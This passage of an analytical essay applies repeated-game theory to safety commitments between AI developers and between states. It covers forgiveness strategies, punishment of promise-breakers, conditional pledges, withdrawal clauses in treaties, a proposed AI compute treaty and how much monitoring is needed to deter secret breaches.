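| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Keeps, but B thinks it broke | Keeps | 3, 3 |
| 3 | Keeps | Breaks | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Breaks | Keeps | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Keeps | Breaks | 0, 5 |

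A and B keep taking turns breaking the commitment, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. Each thinks the other started it, because B believes it is answering a breach in round 2, while A knows it did nothing wrong and sees B's breach in round 3 as unprovoked. If either makes a second false accusation during this run, both break the commitment every round, earning 1 each, until one lets a breach pass. Under grim trigger, the first false accusation would have ended cooperation permanently.

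Developers can limit the damage by forgiving some breaches. At δ = 0.9, a developer can overlook up to about a quarter of its rival's breaches, chosen at random, before the rival gains from occasional breaches. If both developers overlook exactly a quarter, one false accusation leads to three acts of retaliation on average before cooperation resumes. Under tit-for-two-tats, another forgiving strategy, a developer retaliates only after two breaches in a row. A single mistake then doesn't set off retaliation, but a rival that understands the strategy can break the commitment every second round, averaging 4 per round and leaving the forgiving developer with 1.5.

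In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied how people deal with errors. Their 384 participants played games with a δ of 0.875, and in most sessions the computer reversed one move in eight. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. In games that could support cooperation, players kept cooperating in 63 to 77 per cent of rounds after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in comparable games without errors. The successful strategies tolerated a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after a punishment. According to the entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's replication database, a later attempt to repeat the result succeeded.

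Forgiveness didn't make up for frequent errors, however. With the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, players cooperated 78 per cent of the time without errors, 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 59 per cent when it reversed one in eight. Developers also face a harder problem, because the two players always saw the same moves, whereas an accused developer and its accuser may disagree about what happened.

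### Which payoffs matter most

Reciprocity is one way to make a commitment worth keeping. Askell and colleagues list five factors that strengthen a company's incentive to cooperate, and each corresponds to a term in A's decision:

| Factor | Term in the payoff table | Change that helps |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p*, the chance that B keeps the commitment | Rises |
| Shared upside | 3, when both keep it | Rises |
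| Low exposure | 0, when A keeps it alone | Rises |
| Low advantage | 5, when A breaks it alone | Falls |
| Shared downside | 1, when both break it | Falls |

"High trust" in this list means what the first section called confidence. One of the five factors can't simply replace another. In the original table, greater confidence doesn't help until the gap between the 5 and the 3 has closed. If a fine or lost customers cut the 5 to 2, A would keep the commitment whenever it thought B more likely than not to do the same. If the 0 rose to 2 instead, A would rather hold back alone than join B in a race, but it would still prefer to break the commitment while B kept it.

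Repetition directly changes two of the five payoffs and probabilities. Averaged over all rounds at δ = 0.75, the payoff for breaking the commitment while the rival keeps it falls from 5 to 2, because the rival soon retaliates. The payoff for keeping it while the rival breaks it rises from 0 to 0.75, because the developer that kept its word stops holding back after the first round. These changes turn the dilemma into an assurance game, in which greater confidence that the rival will keep its word now helps.

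Askell and colleagues also connect the factors to forces outside the industry. Customers who pay more for safe products raise the payoffs for keeping the commitment (the 3 and the 0), and liability lowers the payoffs for breaking it (the 5 and the 1). A close race increases the temptation to break it by raising the 5, because a small burst of speed is then enough to take the lead.

### Institutions in place of trust

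Cook, Hardin and Levi, in *Cooperation Without Trust?*, argue that a society can function well without much trust because people have other ways to secure cooperation. Business partners can trade without trusting one another if the state enforces their contracts, and an employer can give its staff great responsibility if it monitors them. People in a small community may keep agreements to protect their reputations. They add that distrust can be useful because it gives people a reason to build institutions that reduce their risks.

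Rivals can sometimes set up such institutions themselves. *Whom Can We Trust?*, a later book from the same research programme, describes the Maghrebi traders, medieval long-distance merchants who developed common rules for their dealings because the trade was profitable. A trader who betrayed a partner was likely to lose status and friends as well as income. AI developers also form a small community in which news travels fast, but a company with a decisive lead could withstand a bad reputation in a way that a medieval merchant could not.

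Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes in which companies oversee their own industry. Nuclear power operators have an institute that inspects plants and shares good practices among them, while chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions.

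### Punishing only those who promised

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add promises and punishments to the race between SAFE and UNSAFE developers from the previous section. Before the race, each of two developers decides whether to commit to being SAFE in every round. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If either refuses, both are free to do as they like, and nobody punishes them for being UNSAFE. Developers in the model follow one of five strategies:

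| Strategy | Willing to commit? | Conduct in the race |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | SAFE if the commitment takes effect, otherwise UNSAFE. Never punishes |
| AS-out | No | Always SAFE |
| AU-in | Yes | Always UNSAFE, so it breaks its promise |
| AU-out | No | Always UNSAFE, but openly |
| PS | Yes | SAFE if the commitment takes effect, otherwise UNSAFE. Punishes a partner that breaks it |

Punishment slows down a developer that breaks the commitment. In peer punishment, the partner that kept its word imposes the penalty and loses some of its own speed. In institutional punishment, an outside body such as the European Union imposes the penalty, and the partner loses nothing.

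The payoffs from the previous section show why PS can succeed. In a short race with a 60 per cent chance of disaster, two PS developers are both SAFE and average 51 each per round, less the small cost of making a commitment. If a PS developer meets one that openly refuses to commit, both are UNSAFE and average 30.8, the same as two refusers would get. The PS developer therefore risks very little by offering to commit, and the refuser cannot exploit it.

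An AS-in developer has the same protection against a partner that openly refuses to commit, but none against one that makes a false promise. An AU-in partner that breaks its word averages a payoff of 61 and leaves the AS-in developer with 0.6. Punishment deters this, and AS-in developers benefit when PS developers punish cheats, though they don't share the cost of punishing.

Peer punishment works best when it hurts the developer that broke the commitment much more than the punisher. In one example from Han and colleagues, the breaker's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, which leaves the punisher faster. In another, the punisher gives up its entire speed of 1 to slow the breaker by the same amount, so the breaker stays ahead. Some cheating may then persist, but the race is still safer than it would be if developers could punish UNSAFE conduct but not make commitments.

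An institution avoids this problem because it is not in the race. Han and colleagues find that institutional punishment gives similar results to peer punishment, but less safety if the institution can only slow a violator to the speed of a SAFE developer. They do not model what the institution costs or who pays for it. Peer punishment would suit AI developers that can punish a violator with little harm to themselves. An institution would be better where a rival would harm itself too much by punishing, provided that someone funds the institution and gives it the power to act.

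With either kind of punishment, commitments matter most at intermediate levels of risk. When the risk is very high, developers benefit from SAFE conduct even without a promise, and AS-out is the most common strategy. When the risk is low, most developers openly refuse to commit. Han and colleagues welcome this, because punishing every UNSAFE developer would suppress risk-taking that is beneficial on average. But as in their earlier model, that average excludes harm to anyone outside the race.

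In this model, innocent developers are also never punished, and nobody can leave a commitment partway through the race. Both assumptions make the system look more reliable than a real one would be.

### "We will if they will"

The PS strategy contains a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if named others accept or keep the same terms. Conditional commitments suit an assurance game particularly well. In the table with a shared disaster loss of *d* = 3, each developer gets 3 if both keep the commitment and −2 if both break it, while a developer that holds back alone gets −3. Without a condition, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If A's promise binds only once B has made the same one, A gets 3 if B signs and −2 if B doesn't. B's refusal to sign can no longer leave A holding back alone, so A can make the offer even if it has little confidence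 in B.

Once both have signed, each does best to keep the commitment as long as it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the condition helps the parties reach an agreement but not keep it. Each still gains 2 by breaking the commitment after the other has signed, unless a penalty or losses in later rounds offset that gain.

A conditional promise can also leave everyone waiting. If A promises to slow down once B has slowed down, and B promises the same about A, both can race for years without breaking their word. What economists call suspicious tit-for-tat has the same flaw. A player using this strategy starts by not cooperating and then copies the other side's last move, so two such players never cooperate.

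Developers can avoid this problem by having their promises take effect together, for example on a fixed date after the last signature. Otherwise one developer has to go first for a limited time. With the original payoffs, A gives up 1 if it holds back for one round while B races. If B then follows, A gains 2 in every later round, which is worth 6 at δ = 0.75. A should therefore go first if it thinks there is at least a one in six chance that B will follow. At δ = 0.5, the chance must be at least one in two.

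It is also hard to decide who must sign. A single refusal releases everyone if the promise binds only when every frontier developer accepts it. If it binds when most accept, the signatories may fall behind the developers that stayed out. The condition must also define acceptance, or a reluctant developer can always claim that its rivals have not yet done enough. Developers have made several kinds of conditional pledges, and a later section examines whether they kept them.

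### When retaliation makes everyone less safe

Reciprocity depends on a threat that developers may not want to carry out. Suppose B stops testing its models and A responds by stopping its own tests. In the disaster table, the loss *d* is the same whether one developer breaks the commitment or both do, so A gains 1 by stopping too. In practice, two careless developers are probably more dangerous than one. If A's response adds an expected loss of 1.5 for each of them, A gets −*d* if it keeps testing and −0.5 − *d* if it stops. A therefore does better to keep testing, and B can work this out in advance. This makes the threat to retaliate least believable when it comes from the developers that worry most about disaster.

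A threat to end cooperation for good is also hard to believe because the injured party would lose 2 in every later round, so both sides would soon want a new agreement. In theory, this should limit how much cooperation people can sustain. In an experiment described in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, Embrey and colleagues let players discuss their plans before each choice. If players expected to renegotiate harsh punishments, they should have settled for medium effort, but they rarely did. People may find severe threats more credible than the theory suggests, although these players weren't risking a disaster by carrying them out.

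Developers could instead respond in ways that hurt the breaker without copying the most dangerous part of the breach. If B breaks an agreed speed limit, A could speed up too but continue to test its models and protect their weights. This takes away some of B's advantage, although in a model like Gan's the extra speed is a large part of the danger. A could also publish evidence of the breach, and B might lose customers and staff as a result. Withholding safety research from B would be a poor choice, since A would also suffer in any disaster that followed.

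The developers could also agree on a penalty in advance, with each paying a deposit that it loses if it breaks the commitment. With the original payoffs, a deposit worth more than 2 would remove the gain from a single breach without making anyone's models less safe. It would also deter a breach in the last round, when it is too late to retaliate, as long as a company that expected to win the race still cared about the money. Neither rival could be left to judge its own case, so an outside body would have to hold the money and decide whether a breach had occurred.

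## What happens to a commitment that any party can easily leave?

Reciprocity depends on the threat of ending cooperation, after which each developer in the payoff table earns only 1 per round. A real developer might earn more by finding other partners, or by winning customers and government contracts that the commitment had kept it from pursuing. The outside payoff, *w*, is what a developer earns per round after cooperation ends, whether it left or its partners expelled it.

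### How a better outside payoff weakens the threat

Under grim trigger, a developer that breaks the commitment gets 5 once and *w* in every later round. Keeping is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + *w*δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 2/(5 − *w*). The minimum δ is 0.5 at *w* = 1, as before, and rises to 0.67 at *w* = 2 and 0.8 at *w* = 2.5. At *w* = 3, no δ below 1 is enough, because the developer loses nothing when cooperation ends. If customers shun a developer that broke its word and *w* falls to 0, a δ of 0.4 is enough.

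A higher *w* also leaves rivals less time to detect a breach. In the earlier example, where the race has a 5 per cent chance of being decided each month, rivals can take about 13 months to respond if *w* is 1, but only about eight months if it is 2 and four months if it is 2.5. *w* can differ between developers, and the one with the best prospects outside the commitment is the most likely to break it.

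### Leaving openly or cheating

These limits apply to a developer that breaks its commitment in secret. One that announces its exit gets no surprise gain, because its rivals stop holding back when it does. It earns *w* from the first round, so it gains by leaving only if *w* is greater than 3, whatever its δ. At δ = 0.75, the totals over all rounds are as follows:

| Outside payoff *w* | Keep | Leave openly | Break secretly | Best choice |
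|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 8 | Keep |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 11 | Keep |
| 2.5 | 12 | 10 | 12.5 | Break secretly |
| 3.5 | 12 | 14 | 15.5 | Break secretly |

Secretly breaking the commitment always yields 5 − *w* more than leaving openly. A developer therefore has no reason to leave openly instead of cheating, unless its rivals would catch it at once or it would lose something by cheating that an honest leaver keeps. At *w* = 3.5, a penalty of more than 1.5 for secret breach makes open exit the better choice. At *w* = 2.5, a penalty of more than 0.5 makes the developer keep its commitment.

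Many agreements require a party to keep the commitment for a set time after it announces its exit. Rivals can use this notice period to prepare. If they need six months to get back to full speed and the notice period is three, the party that leaves still has a three-month head start, which is part of the advantage it would have gained by leaving without warning.

Once a developer gives notice, everyone knows when cooperation will end. This creates a last-round problem, in which both sides have reason to start racing before the notice period ends. A notice period therefore needs a penalty that still applies after a developer has decided to leave.

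### Starting small with a new partner

A player can get a high outside payoff by starting again with someone else. In *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009) model players who can end a partnership whenever they like. Each then gets a random new partner who knows nothing of their past. If new partners cooperated from the first round, a player could cheat for a payoff of 5, leave, and earn at least 3 per round elsewhere. The outside payoff *w* would then be at least 3, and players could not sustain cooperation, however patient they were.

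Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara find that when everyone follows the same strategy, partners have to go through an initial period of trust-building. In the payoff table, this could mean that new partners both break the commitment for two rounds, each earning 1 per round, and then cooperate. At δ = 0.75 a new partnership is then worth 8.5 in total instead of 12, or about 2.1 per round. That is low enough to deter cheating, whereas a single round of trust-building would leave *w* at 2.5, which is too high. However, honest partners also have to go through the two low-payoff rounds.

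Cooperation can begin earlier if players follow a mix of strategies, and Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara find that this is more efficient. Information about past conduct also helps. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, players who have reached the cooperative stage can write their partner a reference. Nobody can verify its contents, but even so, having one shortens the trust-building in the next partnership.

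A frontier developer that cheated would struggle to find a partner who hadn't heard about it, so its payoff from leaving should be lower than in these models. Developers can still start small, perhaps by exchanging incident reports before they agree to limit the pace of development. But building trust takes rounds, and a fast race may not have many.

### Can the option to stay out help cooperation?

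In some models, people cooperate more when they are free not to take part. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) studies a game in which each participant either pays 1 into a common pool or pays nothing. The pool is multiplied by a factor *r* and shared equally among all participants. Players can also stay out, as "loners", and receive a fixed income σ. This is less than participants earn in a group where everyone pays, but more than the 0 they earn where nobody does.

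Suppose *r* is 3. In a group of five, each 1 paid in returns only 0.6 to the person who paid it, so every member does better by paying nothing. In a group of two, it returns 1.5, so paying is worthwhile even if the other person doesn't. The option to stay out changes the size of the groups. When most people pay, free riders do well and become more common, until staying out is the better choice. Once most people stay out, the few who take part meet in small groups, where paying is profitable again.

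Cooperators, free riders and loners therefore follow one another in a cycle, without anyone needing to identify or punish free riders. If *r* is 2 or less, cooperation appears only in short bursts between long periods in which most people stay out. If *r* is above 2, the cycle keeps all three types going. In the long run everyone averages σ, exactly what they would have earned if the game had never existed, so the option to stay out only prevents the worst outcome, in which everyone takes part and nobody contributes.

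Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski tested this with 280 students in 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six members of a group. Each could take €1.25 for certain or join a common project, and those who joined then chose whether to contribute €1.25 to it. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.6 and divided the result among everyone who had joined.

For the first seven rounds, the experimenters displayed false decisions to make one choice look the most popular. In round eight, the students responded as the model predicts. They most often stayed out if free riding had looked most popular, paid in if staying out had looked most popular, and took a free ride if paying in had looked most popular. The cycle continued once the display showed the students' real decisions. Over the last 30 rounds, about 32 per cent stayed out, 30 per cent paid in and 38 per cent took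 a free ride. Those who paid in averaged €1.32, free riders €1.46 and those who stayed out €1.25.

Contributions usually fall to almost nothing in public goods games where everyone must take part, so 30 per cent is a real improvement. But that comparison relies on other studies, because no group in this experiment played a compulsory version. The gains from taking part were also small.

The result carries over poorly to AI developers. A loner's income doesn't depend on what the others do, but a developer that stays out of a safety agreement is still exposed to a disaster caused by its rivals. It also usually keeps racing, which makes it an open free rider. Even a company that gave up building frontier models altogether, the closest equivalent to a loner, would still be exposed to such a disaster. The model's reasoning about group size does apply, since a developer receives a larger share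 of the benefit of its own restraint when it has only one or two rivals.

### Why broad agreements tend to ask for little

Group size is also central to the economics of environmental treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, notes that no outside authority can enforce a treaty between states. The treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that members gain by staying in and outsiders don't gain by joining. In both of Barrett's models, one of them a repeated game, such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

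For example, suppose a developer that holds back loses 2.5 but gives each of ten developers, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten hold back, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. If only three do, each of the three still gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. None of them wants to leave, because the other two would then lose by holding back and would stop. No outsider wants to join either, because it gains 3 without holding back and would gain only 1.5 as a fourth member, so the agreement stays at three members out of ten.

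If each member instead lost 9.5 by exercising restraint, restraint would be worthwhile only if all ten took part, and any departure would end it. All ten would then stay, but each would gain only 0.5. In this example, a broad agreement holds only when its members gain little from it. Negotiators can also attract members by asking so little of them that nobody gains much by staying out.

AI developers have an advantage here because few companies work at the frontier. With four developers and the first set of costs, three of the four would still hold back. But each developer would rather be the one left out, earning 3 instead of 0.5, so they might argue for a long time over who that should be.

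Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. One possible method is to restrict trade with outsiders, which would lower the *w* introduced above. Barrett doubts that strong restrictions would be credible or legitimate, and recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Developers could split their commitments in the same way, so that a company that left an agreement on the pace of development would still be bound by one on securing model weights.

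### What treaties say about leaving

Most treaties let their members leave. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, examined a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Of these, 70 per cent have withdrawal clauses, and 19 per cent have escape clauses, which let a member suspend an obligation temporarily without leaving. Only 13 agreements have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. Koremenos argues that the details of these clauses, such as the length of notice, stop states from using them opportunistically.

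Agreements seem to require longer notice of withdrawal when members are more tempted to cheat. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) looked at 86 agreements and found longer notice periods where members had more to gain by defecting, according to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020). We would expect this from the payoff table, since notice removes the gain from defecting by surprise, which matters most in a prisoner's dilemma.

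Peacock and colleagues found that states were more likely to sign environmental agreements with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal, although long notice might be expected to deter them. They studied the withdrawal clauses of 619 agreements and which states signed them, mainly between 2004 and 2014. Few of the agreements had long notice periods. One explanation for the finding is that a state may worry about other states leaving as well as about its own freedom to leave. States also preferred the types of clause they had signed before, perhaps because their advisers stick to what they know. The study covers only signatures, so it doesn't show whether long notice makes states keep their promises.

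Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the presumption is that members may not withdraw from a treaty that has no provision for withdrawal. Even when a state may leave, its duties include good faith and reasonable notice (Helfer, 2010, *Exiting Custom*). It also remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect, so it can't escape the consequences of cheating by withdrawing once its rivals catch it.

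### How states have used their exits

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys treaties on weapons and the environment for lessons about AI. Their exit rules differ considerably:

| Treaty | Notice | Must the leaver cite extraordinary events? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, after a minimum term of about 14 years | No | Japan gave notice, which ended the treaty |
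| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | Yes | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | Yes | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Yes | None |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | One year, after the first four years | No | None |
| START, 1991, on nuclear arsenals | Six months | Yes | None |
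| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | One year, after the first three years | No | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year | Yes | None |

States seldom leave treaties that are easy to leave, but several have broken them while remaining members. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which any member can leave with three months' notice. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted the climate plans due that February. An easy exit evidently doesn't lead states to leave openly when they can fall short with little penalty.

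North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how leaving an agreement can turn into a dispute about breaking it. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and took it back before the notice period ended. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, citing hostile American policy and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Many other members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea to be in violation. North Korea maintains that it has left and that the treaty no longer binds it.

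The United States also had to give reasons when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against attacks by terrorists or rogue states, and pointed to the changes since the Soviet collapse. The treaty allowed withdrawal if "extraordinary events" had endangered a party's "supreme interests", but each party decided for itself whether they had, so Russia had no way under the treaty to stop the United States from leaving.

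Making a party wait before it can leave may protect a commitment more than making it explain why it is leaving. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the agreement's terms delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. The next president rejoined, so the country was out for only 107 days. The delay gave voters time to change the government, but it couldn't prevent a second withdrawal after Trump returned to office.

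### Four months' notice for an AI agreement

Finke applies these lessons to a treaty that limits the compute used to train any one AI system. He assumes that the NATO states and China have signed, that some states with weaker AI programmes have not, and that signatories can't shut down one another's data centres. Under his proposal, the treaty runs for five years while a new organisation works out conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the treaty by two years or let it end. None of the treaties he surveys specifies what must be achieved for its restrictions to end.

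Finke recommends letting signatories withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. If a state outside the treaty acquires enough chips to train a system at the limit and begins building a data centre for them, he wants signatories to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but one frontier facility was built in about four, so Finke treats four months as the longest safe notice. That is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's study. Finke notes that it would need to be shorter still if construction speeds up. The limit may also become less effective as chips and training methods improve, which the next section discusses.

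This reasoning is based on how quickly a signatory may need to escape, but the signatories that stay also need time to respond. Four months may be enough if they have kept their chips and staff and can start a large training run soon after the notice arrives. If they have not kept that capacity, a signatory that prepares during its notice period could gain a long head start. Because a shorter notice period makes escape faster but leaves the others less time to respond, a treaty might need different notice periods for different reasons for leaving, with a short one only when an outsider is catching up.

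Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if there were no dangerous outsider. He cites controversial withdrawals elsewhere and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty let any party end it on two years' notice once a minimum term was over, so its record is better evidence for a long initial term than for having no exit.

As a fixed term runs out, developers that expect no renewal can prepare to race, as Finke points out, and the last-round problem gives them a reason to break the commitment early. A realistic chance of renewal counters these risks. Suppose a breach in the final round would rule out renewal, while renewal would bring lasting cooperation. Each party then keeps the commitment in that round if the chance of renewal is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is one in three at δ = 0.75 and one in nine at δ = 0.9. A fixed term therefore suits parties that expect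 to renew and want a chance to revise the terms, but it is a very poor fit for parties that already plan to leave.

### Exit rules for companies

Some treaty clauses would be weaker if companies copied them. A company that publishes a safety policy can usually rewrite it at short notice, as several developers have done (a later section covers their record). The legal presumption against leaving a treaty doesn't protect rivals that relied on such a policy. If developers want advance notice, they have to promise it to one another explicitly.

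Companies also have less time than countries do. In Gan's example, the whole race lasts 18 months, so a year's notice, as in the Paris Agreement, would cover two thirds of it. A developer is unlikely to accept being bound for that long while an outsider catches up. Notice of weeks or a few months could still work between companies that already have their chips and research teams in place, provided they can check that a departing company keeps the commitment until its notice period ends.

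Having to state a reason for leaving would probably restrain companies even less than it restrains states, because in a fast-moving market a company could plausibly call almost any rival's new model an extraordinary event. A reason is more useful if the agreement names it in advance and someone else can check it, for instance that a developer outside the agreement has trained a system above the agreed compute limit. The other parties can then tell whether the company leaving is responding to a threat that also concerns them or simply wants to get ahead.

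Forfeits are easier to enforce between companies than between states. No court can make Barrett's states pay, whereas two companies in the same country can sign a contract or put up deposits of the kind described earlier, provided competition law allows the agreement. The forfeit for a secret breach should exceed the forfeit for an open exit by more than the 5 − *w* that cheating gains. If the two are equal, a developer that has decided to leave may as well cheat first. A large forfeit for leaving openly would also discourage cautious companies from signing, since they can't know what their outside payoff will be in a few years.

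Companies can also disappear in ways that states rarely do. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia took its place in arms control and negotiated the next treaty with the United States. But a developer's owners can sell it to a company that never signed the agreement, and its leading researchers can resign and found a new company. Neither would count as an exit under a clause modelled on a treaty. An agreement between developers would have to bind any buyer of the business or its model weights, but it still could not bind former staff who start a new company.

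## How much monitoring does a commitment need, and can it be done?

Forfeits, notice periods and threats of retaliation work only if someone detects a breach. Monitoring means any way for one party to learn whether another is keeping its commitment. It can deter breaches even if it misses some, as it usually will.

### How likely must detection be?

Suppose that each time a developer breaks the commitment, its rivals find out with probability *q*, and cooperation then ends for good. With the original payoffs, breaking the commitment for one round gains 2. If the rivals find out, the developer gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ) in total. Keeping is at least as good when

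*q* × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

This simplifies to *q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. The requirement is the same for a developer that plans to cheat for many rounds, because it faces the same choice again each time it goes undetected.

| δ | Minimum *q* | Average rounds until rivals discover a continuing breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 |

A small risk of detection is therefore enough to deter a patient developer. But at δ = 0.9, a developer that cheats anyway, perhaps because it underestimates that risk, goes undetected for nine rounds on average, and its rival gets 0 in each. The level of monitoring that deters careful developers may therefore give little protection if a rival is reckless.

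A higher outside payoff *w* raises the minimum *q*. At δ = 0.9, the minimum rises from 0.11 to 0.22 if *w* is 2, and to 0.44 if *w* is 2.5. A deposit lowers the minimum. At δ = 0.6, it falls from 0.67 to 0.25 if a developer would forfeit a deposit of 5 when caught. In a last round, with no future cooperation to lose, the same deposit would require a *q* of at least 0.4.

Inspectors can also raise false alarms, which end cooperation between honest developers and weaken deterrence. A developer that expects to be punished even if it is honest risks less by cheating, and cooperation that will probably end soon by accident is less worth protecting. With these payoffs, each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate per round raises the minimum *q* by two percentage points. At δ = 0.9, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate raises the minimum from 11 to 21 per cent and reduces honest partners' total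 payoff by about a fifth.

When breaches are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a developer breaks its commitment in one round out of 20, and inspectors catch half of these breaches but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest rounds. Almost two thirds of their alarms are then false. A sensible response to a first alarm would be to inspect more closely, and to retaliate only if that confirms the breach.

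### Why time runs out during a pause

A secret breach can become more dangerous as an agreement ages, but the formula treats every round alike. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop developing stronger AI systems while continuing their safety research. One country, the leader, is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it. The time it has to do this is the response window.

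A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, twice the leader's head start. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from picking up the leader's methods. As the gap closes, it has fewer methods left to pick up, so its progress slows. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating later has the same models but more research capacity, so it needs less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

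In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly advances and its rival fails to respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts and both get 1.0. Pausing is therefore at least as good as cheating, on average, if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

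With 12 months to detect a breach, inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of doing so even if evidence takes 31 months on average to turn up. With only six months, they need to find evidence twice as fast to keep the same chance, which in this model costs twice as much. Each country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint and would rather race than pay more than that for monitoring, so the agreement can hold only if enough monitoring to deter a secret advance costs each country 1.5 or less.

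| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Within the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, when the window is down to 6.9 months. Gan also calculates how other conditions would move that date:

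| Condition | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|
| Original example | Month 18.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause itself safer. Gan assumes that it lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Cooperation is then worth more, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring. At half the monitoring cost, the model stops applying at month 31.8, because after that the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up. In this model the window shrinks because compute grows, so an agreement that also froze each side's stock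 of chips would stop it shrinking.

Rivals that are closer together have less time to respond. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and an agreement can't begin unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Gan's parties are countries, but the same reasoning would apply to companies with similar models and chip counts.

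The dates depend heavily on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. Gan also tries the risks from the paper's own simulation, in which the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent with racing and 2.3 per cent with a completed pause. At those odds, a leader would rather let the follower advance than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made a race more survivable. Cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28 per cent risk, countries gain less from cooperating and the agreement lasts only 0.1 months.

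The model also treats the leader's position as lost once the follower overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the final milestone first. The dates therefore matter only if even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a country could use it against its rival.

Here too, just enough monitoring to deter cheating leaves a large risk, because a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Lowering that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring and reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, so the figures leave out the harm from false alarms.

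### Checking less as trust grows

Monitoring is expensive, so parties may want to do less of it once a partner has proved reliable. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as this reduction in monitoring. Researchers can measure it by counting how often one player checks another, without asking what either thinks. In their repeated games, each check on whether a partner cooperated reduces the player's payoff.

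Tit-for-tat checks its partner's move in every round, and each check reduces its payoff. The trusting strategy begins in the same way, but once its partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, it checks only one round in four, at random, and cooperates in the others without checking. If it catches its partner defecting, it returns to tit-for-tat for good. In a game of 50 rounds between cooperative partners, it makes about 15 checks instead of 50.

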